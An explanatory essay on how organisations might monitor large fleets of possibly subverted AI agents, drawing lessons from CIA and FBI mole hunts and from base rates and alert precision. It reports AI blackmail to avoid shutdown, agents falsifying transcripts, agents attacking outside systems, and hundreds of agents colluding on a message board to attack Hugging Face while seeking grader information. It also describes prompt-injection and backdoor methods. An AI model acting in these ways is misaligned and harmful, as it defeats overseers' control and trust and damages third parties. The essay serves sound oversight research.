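# The costs of suspicion when overseeing many possibly subverted AI agents

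## What a subverted AI agent is, and how organisations look for traitors

An AI agent is a computer system, built around an AI model, that uses software tools to carry out tasks for someone. It may write and run code, answer email, search the web or pay a bill. The term has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, defines an agent as a system that "uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks" for a user. Agents can also hand parts of a task to sub-agents and work alongside one another.

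An organisation's fleet is all the agents it runs. Most fleets consist of many copies of a few models, and a thousand agents may differ only in their instructions, their tools and what they have read so far. Li and Bye (2026) summarise work at the research group Epoch AI in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They count one continuously running session of a model as one agent, and estimate that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Human staff could read only a very small fraction of what that many agents do.

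A subverted agent works against the interests of those who deployed it. The term covers agents that follow an outsider's orders and agents with a fault from training, because either can do the same damage with the same access. An agent that deletes the wrong file while trying to follow its instructions has made a mistake and is not subverted, although its record may look much the same as a subverted agent's.

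### How an agent comes to work against its organisation

The simplest way to subvert an agent is to give it hostile text. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and can mistake one for the other. A prompt injection is an attack that exploits this confusion. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions, and the user's email agent obeys them by collecting sensitive messages and forwarding them to the attacker.

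In a harmless demonstration, Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave an algebra quiz to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex. One version of the file held an extra problem that was invisible on the page but that software could extract. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the hidden problem anyway. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites using the same trick to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. Mascellino (2026) also reports, in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, that another vendor, Barracuda, found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants along with their human users. Both findings are evidence of attempts, but they don't measure how often agents obey.

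Many agents keep a memory, a record they carry from one task to the next. An attacker who plants something false there can influence the agent long after the original message is gone. A compromised tool is similarly dangerous because its output goes straight into the text the model works from.

Tampering can also happen before the organisation runs the model. Someone with access to the training data, or to the weights (the numbers that fix how a model behaves), can build in a fault that appears only under chosen conditions. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what vetting people can teach about AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) cite experiments in which researchers trained models to behave differently from a certain date onwards. Further training meant to make the models safe did not remove all of the deception. Martin and Mercer suggest that a hostile state might get an organisation to acquire such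 a system without knowing it. An upgrade carries the same risk if it gets less scrutiny than the original purchase.

An agent with no fault of its own can still serve a dishonest operator. Martin and Mercer give the example of an employee who tells an agent to forget its previous instructions and hand over the salaries of senior managers. The person and the agent cause this kind of harm jointly, so an analysis of the agent alone will miss it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) found such an oversight when it compared a research exercise about an imaginary company, RobotCorp, with British guidance on human insiders. The exercise had left out an AI's influence over employees and the possibility that an AI might open the company's systems to a malign third party.

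Training can also give an agent goals that nobody intended, without any attacker being involved. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "agentic insider threat". It compares such an agent to an employee who has absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's aims, passes every audit and does valuable work until circumstances change. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect the problem, but this is true only by definition, because the survey counts only agents that behave correctly under test. Tests may still expose other agents with unintended goals.

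The best-known laboratory evidence dates from June 2025, when the AI developer Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email account. The messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) reports that most of the 16 models in similar tests showed some propensity to blackmail, and that Anthropic later measured a blackmail rate near zero in a newer model. The researchers had designed the scenarios to produce a conflict, so the tests established that models can act this way but not how often they would in ordinary work.

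Finally, agents influence one another. Hostile instructions can spread through shared memory and messages, and agents can also draw each other into misconduct with no outsider involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents found an unsanctioned message board, and some 700 of them took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Below, "common-cause subversion" means that many agents turn together because they share a model, a source of instructions or a channel of communication.

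### Mole hunts and insider-threat programmes

A mole is a member of an intelligence service who secretly works for a hostile one, and a mole hunt is the search for that person. The hunt usually begins with a loss or a tip: an operation fails, a source disappears, or a defector reports a traitor. Investigators draw up an access list of everyone who knew the leaked secret. They narrow it by comparing each person's movements, contacts and bank accounts with the timing of the losses, then interview those who remain. Many services also use the polygraph, an instrument that records bodily signs such as pulse and breathing during questioning.

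None of these tools is reliable alone. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraphs while spying for Moscow and spending far more than his known income. Exposing him took a financial investigation, reports from sources and an inquiry across agencies, as Graves recounts.

An insider-threat programme is a standing effort to detect and deter harm by people with authorised access, and it runs whether or not anything has gone missing. Martin, who once headed the British government's protective-security agency, and Mercer divide its measures by when they apply. Before an organisation trusts an applicant, it checks identity, criminal record and work history, and perhaps looks for heavy debts. Once the person has access, it watches for changes, because most known insiders turned after they had joined. Software searches audit logs, the records of who opened or altered what, for unusual behaviour,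 and colleagues can report their worries through confidential channels. Governance and workplace culture support both stages. Martin and Mercer concede that many customary practices in this field have limited evidence behind them, and the same weakness would apply if those practices were used on AI.

If a secret has certainly leaked through one of thirty people, each of them is a serious suspect before the inquiry begins. But a programme that routinely screens thousands of employees is looking for something very rare, so the same piece of evidence gives less reason to suspect someone.

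### What an alert is worth

In a fleet, a monitor, usually another AI model, screens the agents by reading their records and raises an alert when a run looks suspicious. Suppose 10 agents in a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 are subverted, and each agent does one run. The monitor raises an alert on nine of the subverted agents and about 1% of the innocent ones.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Subverted | 9 | 1 |
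| Not subverted | 100 | 9,890 |

The base rate is the share of agents that are subverted before anyone looks at the evidence, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The subverted agent that raised no alert is a miss. The 100 innocent agents that did raise one are false positives. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a truly subverted agent:

9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

This monitor classifies 99% of the fleet correctly, but eleven of every twelve alerts are still false, mostly because so few of the agents are subverted. If 1,000 agents in the fleet were subverted, the same monitor would raise 900 true alerts and 90 false ones, a precision of 91%. The probability that an alert is true therefore depends on how common subverted agents are, as well as on the monitor's error rates.

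The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the monitor raises an alert. With a higher threshold, the monitor in the table might flag only six of the ten subverted agents and 20 innocent ones. Precision would rise to 23%, but the monitor would miss four subverted agents instead of one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false positive.

### The case for treating AI as an insider

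Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that governments should extend their insider programmes to AI. The memorandum comes mainly from Apollo Research, which studies misbehaviour in AI models. They read American definitions of insider risk as requiring that an insider has authorised access and takes actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not.

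The US Department of War has put AI models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. Pistillo and colleagues collect tests in which models sabotaged work, blackmailed people, passed on information covertly, tried to copy themselves elsewhere, widened their own access or lied to their overseers. The memorandum matches this conduct to categories that security officials already use. For example, covert whistleblowing with classified material would count as a leak. Most existing rules, however, define an insider as a person and may not cover models.

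Pistillo and colleagues call the resulting risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. They want agencies to adapt familiar measures, such as continuous vetting and monitoring activity on classified networks. For AI, that would mean hostile testing under real job conditions, continuous monitoring that can block an action, and further controls in case both fail. They acknowledge that an AI that misbehaves in contrived tests will not necessarily misbehave in deployment.

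The argument is persuasive about harm, because a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaked it, but it is weaker on detection. Many checks on people look for a motive, such as debts, sudden wealth or suspicious associates. As Graves puts it, models do not betray for money, ideology, coercion or ego. Even Martin and Mercer, who favour borrowing from personnel security, grant that none of the usual checks on applicants maps directly onto an AI. They offer looser analogies, such as treating a model's published test results as a kind of CV. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, their commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, adds that practitioners struggle to find valid early signs in humans and have even less idea what to look for in an AI. Access lists and activity logs carry over well to AI, but checks on a person's private life have no obvious counterpart.

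### Where an AI agent differs from a human insider

Investigators can pause an agent, copy it, reset it and run the copy through the same situation many times, changing one detail at a time, which no intelligence service can do with an officer. Researchers can also examine some of what happens inside a model. Graves describes an Anthropic method that partly translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one case, a model cheated on a training task while its internal activity concerned how to avoid detection. But the method also suggested that models registered that they were being tested more often than they said so in their written answers. A copy under examination may therefore behave better than the original did at work.

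An organisation can log everything an agent does, because the agent acts only through software that the organisation controls, whereas a human spy can pass on a secret in a park and leave no record. But even a complete log can contain false information. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale.

Fear of dismissal or prison restrains human insiders and keeps them from repeatedly testing an organisation's defences, but an AI agent has no career to lose. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher on the control of AI systems, makes this point in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*. A reader of the post replied that current agents have nothing to gain from behaving well or lose from behaving badly. Deterrence would therefore have to work on the outsiders who might manipulate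 them. Wrongly suspending an agent does less harm in some ways than wrongly suspending a person, because the agent loses no salary or reputation, but its work still stops, as does the work of anyone waiting for it.

Another reader of Shlegeris's post compared 100 software developers with 100 agents running on one model. A manager who dismisses a reckless developer loses about 1% of the team, but if one agent misbehaves because of a flaw in the model, all 100 have that flaw and any remedy affects all of them. A monitor running on the same model would have the flaw too, which is a reason to follow Martin and Mercer's suggestion that models from different vendors check each other's work.

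Shlegeris adds that companies guard against customers with automatic restrictions, because customers are numerous and need little access, but guard against engineers by having other engineers review their work, because engineers are few and need wide access. Agents that do engineers' work would need wide access and would also outnumber the people watching them. Shlegeris is unsure that they would need such wide access, and several readers thought that agents with narrow roles and separate permissions could do most of the work. If those readers are wrong, companies will have to rely on monitoring and decide how readily to suspect an agent.

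Intelligence services have both suspected loyal staff and missed real spies. The CIA's mole hunt of the 1960s damaged the careers of loyal officers, while Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside the FBI for more than two decades. If an organisation with thousands of AI agents lowers its threshold for suspicion, it will miss fewer subverted agents, but it will also stop more innocent ones, have more alerts to review and cause more friction with the staff who rely on the agents.

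## What too much suspicion and too little have each cost

### The search for moles at the CIA

James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff, whose job was to protect the agency from hostile spies, from 1954 to 1974. He had some reason to expect a traitor. As an officer in wartime London, he had learned how the British caught nearly all of Germany's agents in Britain and used many of them to send false information back. He came to believe that the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, was doing the same to the West. In 1959 the Soviets arrested Petr Popov, a Soviet officer who had been spying for the CIA, and in 1963 Angleton's old friend Kim Philby, a former British intelligence officer, fled to Moscow and proved to be a Soviet spy.

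In December 1961 a mid-level KGB officer named Anatoliy Golitsyn defected in Helsinki. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011), an article in the CIA's own journal, draws on classified internal studies to show how little Golitsyn knew at first hand about spies in the agency. His one lead was an agent called "Sasha", who had worked for the CIA in Germany and had a Polish-sounding surname that began with K and ended in "ski". At one point Golitsyn said the KGB had no agent in the CIA as senior as the head of a country desk.

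CIA officers showed Golitsyn a list of employees with Slavic names, and he picked out Klibanski, the birth name of Serge Peter Karlow, who had served in Germany. The FBI investigated Karlow and concluded in 1963 that he was not Sasha, but the CIA pressed him to resign anyway, reportedly at Angleton's urging. A year later, further details from Golitsyn led to Igor Orlov, a contract agent who had gone by Aleksandr Kopatskiy (Sasha is a common short form of Aleksandr). By then Orlov no longer worked for the CIA.

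Investigators had now found the man the lead pointed to, but the search grew. Golitsyn asked for the CIA's personnel and operational files, offering to use his knowledge of KGB methods to find more spies, and Angleton backed him. In October 1964 Golitsyn told the CIA's director that five employees were moles and that there could well be 30. The next month the CIA and the FBI opened a joint investigation called HONETOL, apparently a combination of the names of J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, and Anatoliy Golitsyn. The FBI lost faith in Golitsyn and withdrew in February 1965, and the CIA continued alone.

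Royden finds that only the accusation against Orlov drew on something Golitsyn had learned inside the KGB. Golitsyn inferred the others from the KGB's usual habits and from the files the CIA had lent him. He linked the suspects by their service in Berlin in the late 1950s. One of them, David Murphy, headed the division that ran operations against the Soviet Union and had refused Golitsyn some of its files. Royden thinks Golitsyn accused Murphy partly out of pique.

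This was a much weaker way of choosing suspects than an access list. Plenty of loyal officers had also served in Berlin, and a posting there did not connect anyone to a particular leak. Angleton's theory was also hard to disprove. He reasoned that Soviet deception on such a scale could work only if moles reported back on how the CIA was reacting to it, so the moles had to exist and only their identities were in question. When another defector, Yuriy Nosenko, contradicted Golitsyn, Angleton took him for a KGB plant.

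### How many people the search harmed

Published figures run from a handful to more than 120, largely because they count different things. Time's *Stalking The Red Intruders* reports that some 40 officers of the Soviet division came under suspicion and that the CIA seriously investigated 14 of them. The grounds, according to Time, were Russian origin or a surname beginning with K. The CIA's *JFK Case* (2019), a set of extracts from an internal history of the counterintelligence staff, mentions secret investigations of more than 40 serving officers over many years. That figure covers investigations across the agency, whereas Time's 40 covers suspicion in one division.

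The largest number, more than 120 careers "damaged or destroyed", comes from a Deseret News report on the journalist David Wise's book *Molehunt*. It counts harm rather than investigations, and an officer could lose a promotion to a rumour without being investigated, but the newspaper does not explain how Wise arrived at the number. Cleveland Cram, a retired CIA officer, reviewed the same book in the Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Of Moles and Molehunters* (1993) and took from it a figure of more than 50 cases. He thought the search had concentrated on only a handful of people. The figure of about forty investigations has the best support because it comes from the agency's own files.

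After Angleton left, his successors assigned a lawyer to read every HONETOL file. He spent more than a year on them and found nothing of merit in any, so the search's precision among serving officers was zero. The CIA historian wrote that "actual leads were very few; suspects were very many."

Being cleared did not always help the accused. The FBI saw no basis for investigating Richard Kovich, a case officer on Golitsyn's list, but the accusation froze his career. The FBI also declined to investigate Murphy in 1965, and Angleton's own staff cleared him in 1970 after a thorough review. Angleton still distrusted Murphy, which may have contributed to Angleton's dismissal.

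The *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1989* (1988) allowed the CIA's director, for one year, to pay, reinstate or promote former employees whose careers had suffered unfairly from allegations of disloyalty. No court could review the director's decisions. Karlow received close to $500,000 and a medal in 1989, 26 years after he lost his job. Reports conflict on how many others benefited. Time describes three officers who sued and won six-figure sums, whereas Deseret News reports that every officer who suffered received compensation. The Deseret News claim is doubtful because the act required a separate finding for each person and few recipients are known.

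### What it did to operations against the Soviet Union

Angleton's theory did its greatest damage to recruitment. Nearly all of the CIA's best Soviet sources had volunteered, and he came to believe that almost every important volunteer was a KGB plant. Veterans of the period told Royden's sources that operations were paralysed.

In 1976 a team under the retired officer John Hart wrote an internal CIA study of the period, three chapters of which have been declassified (CIA, 2019). Hart's team explains that the theory kept the CIA from using the most basic test of a source, whether independent sources confirm his information. If the KGB might be directing every source, none could be treated as independent, and two might agree only because the KGB had given them the same story. In 1964 Nosenko suggested that the CIA approach two Soviet diplomats he knew, one in New York and one in Paris. The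 CIA had reliable information from elsewhere that both men might be open to recruitment, but the Soviet division took this as a sign that the KGB was offering them to the CIA.

Hart's team claimed a large loss but documented few cases. It had no time to search the files of operations that officers had considered and dropped, and it could not determine how hard the CIA later pursued the two diplomats. It said "nobody knows" how many more agents and defectors a friendlier agency might have gained.

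Other accounts describe individual losses. Yuri Loginov, a KGB officer, gave the CIA useful intelligence for more than six years. Angleton decided he was a plant, and someone exposed him to the authorities in South Africa, where he was working under cover. In 1969 they handed him to West Germany to trade in a spy exchange with the East. A CIA review ten years later found he had been honest, according to Time. Wise reports, in the Deseret News account, that suspicions left over from the Angleton years led the agency to turn away Adolf Tolkachev three times before he became its most important Soviet source of the 1980s.

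The record supports a serious loss of Soviet sources under Angleton, but not a complete halt to operations. The CIA kept working with Dmitriy Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, through the 1960s and 1970s, although Angleton insisted throughout that Moscow controlled him. *The James Angleton Phenomenon* (Robarge, 2009), by the CIA's chief historian, lists the claim that Angleton shut down Soviet operations among those that are not completely true or demonstrable. The agency was also hard to approach before Golitsyn arrived. Oleg Penkovskiy, perhaps the most valuable Soviet source of the period, failed several times to reach it before he got through in 1960.

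The hunt also let a real spy escape. According to Cram, Golitsyn had confused two Soviet sources in Germany, Orlov and an American military officer who passed CIA reports to the KGB. Nosenko had given the CIA a second lead to the officer, but the counterintelligence staff distrusted Nosenko and never matched his lead with Golitsyn's. Cram believes the two leads together would very likely have exposed the officer.

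Secrecy did further damage. When George Kalaris took over the counterintelligence staff in 1975, he found that the operational divisions told it nothing of substance. The staff had also withheld leads the divisions could have used, including material from an FBI source who had supplied many Soviet military intelligence documents. Kalaris's people recovered several boxes of classified papers from Golitsyn's farmhouse, including personnel files on CIA officers. Angleton had given them to Golitsyn, an outsider, to help catch people who might leak the agency's secrets.

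### The case for Angleton, and the question of Ames

Angleton was right about the general danger. Robarge argues that the Soviet record of penetrating Western services justified Angleton in presuming that the CIA had been penetrated too. In the 1950s his staff usefully urged caution in an agency eager to get sources behind the Iron Curtain, and its information later helped expose Soviet spies in several Western countries. Robarge still judges that Angleton did more harm than good. In his view, Angleton lost his sense of proportion just when Western intelligence most needed a competent search for spies, and he had only Golitsyn as a source to guide it.

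Richard Helms, who directed the CIA from 1966 to 1973, told Time that Angleton deserved credit because no hostile service had penetrated the agency during Angleton's tenure. Cram calls this nonsense, because Karl Koecher, a translator who worked for Czechoslovak intelligence, and a long-term Chinese agent both got in during that time. Robarge notes that Cram was not a neutral judge, but both of Cram's counterexamples are correct. Robarge himself claims only that, apart from Sasha, there were no known Soviet penetrations in those years.

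Even that is weak evidence about whether the hunt worked, because an agency that finds no mole may have none or may have searched badly. In October 1993, Cram himself described the Czechoslovak and Chinese agents as the only moles known to have penetrated the CIA. Aldrich Ames had by then been spying for eight years, and the FBI arrested him in 1994.

Some also defend Angleton by citing Ames as evidence that the reaction against Angleton left the agency exposed. There certainly was a reaction. Robarge describes an "anti-Angleton orthodoxy" that took hold very quickly after Angleton's dismissal, and in 1977 the counterintelligence staff was preparing to manage with fewer people while still sorting through his files. The response to Ames was also slow. In 1985 and 1986 the CIA and the FBI lost nearly every important source they had against the Soviet Union, but they did not form a joint team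 to find out why until 1991. By March 1993 the team had compelling evidence against Ames, but its final report presented him only as one of 40 CIA employees with access to the lost operations.

But the FBI was just as slow, and it had never had a mole hunter like Angleton. The comparison is imperfect, since the FBI had taken part in HONETOL and seen where it led. Still, its conduct suggests that an agency can overlook such losses without having gone through a purge. Angleton's methods also seem unlikely to have caught Ames, since they picked out people with Slavic names and Berlin postings and missed Koecher. The reaction to Angleton may well have delayed the search for Ames after 1985, but there is little evidence that it is why he could spy in the first place.

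### Robert Hanssen and the FBI's trust in its own people

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and worked mainly on Soviet counterintelligence. He spied for Moscow from 1979 to 1981, from 1985 to 1991 and from 1999 until his arrest in February 2001. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (Justice Department, Office of the Inspector General, 2003) calls him the most damaging spy in the Bureau's history. He betrayed dozens of human sources, and the Soviets executed at least three of them. He also sold American plans for nuclear war, information on new weapons and details of active espionage investigations. His spying from 1985 to 1991 alone contributed to hundreds of millions of dollars in damage to intelligence programmes.

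Hanssen was not especially careful. He deposited KGB cash in an account under his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters, and in 1993 he walked up to a Russian officer in a garage and introduced himself as an FBI agent. He lasted so long because the FBI assumed its employees would stay loyal. In 25 years it never gave him a polygraph test or asked for a detailed account of his finances. It re-examined his background once, in 1996, and did not follow up on the warning signs it found.

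In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. The supervisor dismissed the report, and no procedure required him to pass it on. Hanssen also repeatedly mishandled secrets and once tried to install password-breaking software on his FBI computer, explaining that he had wanted to connect a colour printer. Nobody recorded any of these breaches in his personnel or security file, so no one could see the pattern.

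After Ames was arrested in 1994, managers in the FBI's National Security Division asked for random polygraph tests. The Bureau's most senior managers refused, largely because they feared false positives. Their concern was reasonable, because the FBI would have tested many loyal agents to find very few spies, and any loyal agent who failed might have gone through something like Karlow's experience. The tests might not have caught Hanssen, since Ames had passed his. By 1994 Hanssen had also finished his most active period of spying, so the refusal could have affected only how soon the FBI discovered it and whether he started again.

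Hanssen might well have been deterred, since he told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection very great. But he thought a requirement to disclose his finances would have deterred him most, and the FBI could have introduced that without using the polygraph.

The FBI's neglect of its computer records is harder to defend. From 1995 it kept its case files in a system that could record each user's searches, but it did not review those records unless someone had already alleged wrongdoing. Hanssen ran thousands of searches for secrets he had no need to know. He also regularly searched for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians, to check whether he was under investigation. Very few innocent agents would have searched for those exchange sites. The Inspector General concluded that an audit would have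 identified him as someone to investigate. It would have required no interrogations and cast suspicion on few loyal people.

In the 1990s the FBI put enormous resources into finding a mole who turned out to be Hanssen, one of its own agents. It spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer, Brian Kelley, without opening even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees. The CIA under Angleton had made similar errors, suspecting dozens of loyal officers while ignoring a good lead to a real spy. An organisation can therefore be too suspicious and too trusting at the same time, and becoming more or less suspicious of everyone corrects only one of these errors.

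The damage from too little suspicion is easier to document than the damage from too much. Once the FBI knew about Hanssen, investigators could list the sources and documents he had betrayed, but nobody can list the Soviet officers who would have helped the CIA if it had been more welcoming. An organisation that counts only documented losses will therefore tend to underestimate the harm its suspicion has done.

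### What each error would cost an AI fleet

Much the same kinds of loss would arise in a fleet of AI agents.

| Error | Cost | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping an innocent agent | Work stopped or discarded | Other agents have already built on its output |
| | Delay | People or agents are waiting for the result |
| | Reviewers' time | Records are long, or alerts are frequent |
| | Lost cooperation | Staff repeatedly lose work without an explanation |
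| | Good information ignored | The agent was reporting a real problem |
| Missing a subverted agent | Theft | The agent has wide access and a way to send data out |
| | Sabotage | Nobody checks the work before using it |
| | Spread | Agents share memory, messages or a model |
| | Weaker oversight | The agent reviews others or can alter their records |

Stopping innocent agents can quickly waste a lot of time. The monitor in the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 raised alerts on 100 innocent agents. As a rough estimate, suppose each waits four hours for a reviewer, who then takes half an hour to clear it. The agents lose 400 hours waiting, and the reviewers spend 50 hours on false alerts. If each stopped agent also holds up two others for those four hours, the total wait rises to 1,200 hours. If this happened every day, the false alerts alone would occupy more than six full-time reviewers.

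If the organisation pauses an agent and saves its state, the agent can resume where it left off. If the organisation discards the agent's work, it has to redo the task and decide what to do with everything other agents have made from that work. Pausing an agent by mistake therefore usually does less harm than discarding its work by mistake, but not if the pause interrupts repairs to a hospital's computer system.

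Lost cooperation is harder to measure. Kalaris found that the operational divisions were telling the CIA's counterintelligence staff almost nothing, though the staff's own secrecy probably contributed as much as its suspicions. Employees who lose an afternoon's work to every false alarm would have a similar reason to move their tasks to unmonitored tools. The organisation would then have more friction and less information, and the agents it could not watch might include the subverted ones.

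Overseers could also discard true warnings. A suspected agent may have reported a real flaw or attack, and if its overseers treat everything it has written as tainted, they repeat the CIA's mistake with Nosenko's lead to the military officer. Some suspicion is justified, however, when two copies of one model give the same account, because a single fault could affect both. Hart's team criticised the CIA for assuming a common controller without evidence, but in a fleet the common model is known. Overseers therefore need confirmation from another source, such as a different model or the logs of the computer on which the agent ran.

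Hanssen copied documents and disks over years and left packages of them for the Russians to collect. An AI agent with similar access and an open internet connection could send out as much in a single run.

The two spy cases are less informative about sabotage, because moles generally want their employer's work to continue so that they can keep reporting on it. Subverted agents may have no such reason to keep the work going. An agent that writes software can plant a fault that remains after the agent is gone, and finding it may require reviewing everything the agent worked on.

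Subversion can spread much more easily among AI agents than among people. Hanssen once suggested that the KGB try to recruit his closest friend, a military attaché, but the KGB would have had to approach him individually, which was slow and risky. A subverted agent can leave instructions in a shared memory where hundreds of others will read them. The OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did so without a human recruiting them.

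Several of the harms that suspicion does to people would largely disappear with AI agents. Suspending an agent doesn't damage a career that Congress might later have to restore. A service that drives out an experienced officer may need decades to rebuild the lost knowledge, but an organisation can start another copy of a model within minutes, if it has kept what the first copy learned on the job. Innocent agents do not go home and worry that they will be suspected next. Some of this would need rethinking if AI systems turned out to have interests of their own.

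The exception is an alert that points to the person using the agent. An employee wrongly suspected of telling an agent to steal data faces the same consequences as Karlow and Kovich did. Evidence that is enough to suspend an agent, because suspension does little harm, may not be enough to accuse its operator.

Monitoring can deter people from wrongdoing. Hanssen said that a serious risk of being caught would have deterred him, so a check could have been worthwhile even if it never caught anyone. Agents may be much harder to deter, so monitoring a fleet of them has to be justified mainly by the subverted agents it finds and the harm it stops.

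If all 10,000 agents in a fleet run on one model, an organisation that wrongly suspects the model may lose the work of every agent, and one that wrongly trusts it may fail to notice that every agent is subverted.

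## Estimating how many agents may be subverted at once

An organisation needs to estimate what share of its agents are subverted before it can interpret an alert, and intelligence agencies have guessed both too high and too low. The CIA under Angleton searched for far more moles than it had, and the FBI acted as though it had none while it was employing one, Hanssen.

A single rate is usually good enough for people, because disloyal insiders are rare and mostly act separately. Ames and Hanssen both spied for Moscow in the late 1980s, but each had volunteered on his own, so catching one gave little reason to suspect his colleagues. Spy rings exist, and Kim Philby belonged to one, but Soviet recruiters had to win over its members one at a time.

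Agents that share a model, an instruction or a channel can be subverted together, and the average number of subverted agents can then be badly misleading. Suppose there are two fleets of 10,000 agents. In the first, each agent has an independent 0.6% chance of being subverted, so the number of subverted agents is nearly always between 40 and 80. In the second, there are usually about 10, but there is a 1% chance that a common cause has subverted half the fleet. Both fleets average about 60 subverted agents, but the second will almost never have close to 60. An organisation that hired enough reviewers for 60 would usually have too many for the second fleet, and would have far too few if a common cause had subverted half of it. The organisation needs to estimate how often agents are subverted separately, how likely a common cause is, and how much of the fleet it would affect.

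There is experimental evidence that copies of a model fail together. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on the same small model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks where either failed. Two agents that each failed independently half the time would fail together on a third of such tasks. Giving one agent a different model weakened the link significantly, but choosing that model from another vendor made no further measurable difference. The benefit of having models from different vendors check each other's work, as Martin and Mercer suggest, may therefore come mainly from using different models. These were ordinary failures rather than subversion, and some may have passed from one agent to the other in the handoff.

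### Measured rates

Rates of misbehaviour vary greatly with conditions. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 runs, fewer than one in 10,000, set off moderate alerts, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. None set off the highest-level alert, which OpenAI reserves for serious signs such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, though employees probably notice only the conspicuous ones.

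Tests can look for a particular kind of subversion. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. The tests confirmed no instance of sabotage. Such a result is more reassuring when there are more runs. If 3,000 independent runs produce no case, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level. But even thousands of runs on similar tasks are weak evidence of how the same model would behave on a different kind of task.

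The institute found a much higher rate in late July 2026, when it set agents a cybersecurity challenge. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 attempts (8%) across seven models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026).

An average incident rate can hide a cluster. After four incidents in which Claude attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe, a rate of fewer than one in two million. However, all four came from tests built by a single partner. Claude had been told it was offline in those tests, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The average therefore greatly understates the risk in that partner's tests and overstates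 it everywhere else.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of common-cause subversion began on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI started launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit flaws in software. The agents ran on several models, and OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation. Wijk and colleagues, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reconstructed what followed, relying heavily on AI tools to read the records.

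Late on 8 July, one agent left a request for help where others could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted on what became a message board, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. On the morning of 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part. After one of them demonstrated a way in, the share rose to over 90% of the 533 agents active there at the height of the attack. Those 533 had all been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and some may have taken part only briefly.

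Exposure to the board thus subverted nearly all of a large group within a day, but most copies of the same models took no part. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, about 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. If it launched more, these shares were smaller.

Neither percentage measures the chance that a randomly chosen agent would join if shown the board, because agents mostly found the board when they were stuck. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. An agent with an easier task might have read the board without joining.

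Most of the thousands of agents that stayed out had probably never found the board, so they should not be counted as having refused. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take part, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes others that "walked away". These cases show that copies can respond differently to the same messages, but they were rare.

The agents had more in common than the board. Wijk and colleagues used an AI tool to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, though the researchers had little time to check its work. The tool classified 97 as looking for information about the program that would mark their tests, but only 25 as acting on another agent's assignment and 21 as trying to help their peers. Most seem to have joined because they already had the same problem. Many also had the same training, and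 OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model involved.

A base rate also depends on the conditions a model runs under, so an organisation that changes those conditions needs a new estimate. In a follow-up experiment, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get. OpenAI's monitors had covered most of its internal coding work but were not running on the tests that led to the attack, so OpenAI got no warning of it from a low rate in the monitored work.

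### What one subverted agent implies about the rest

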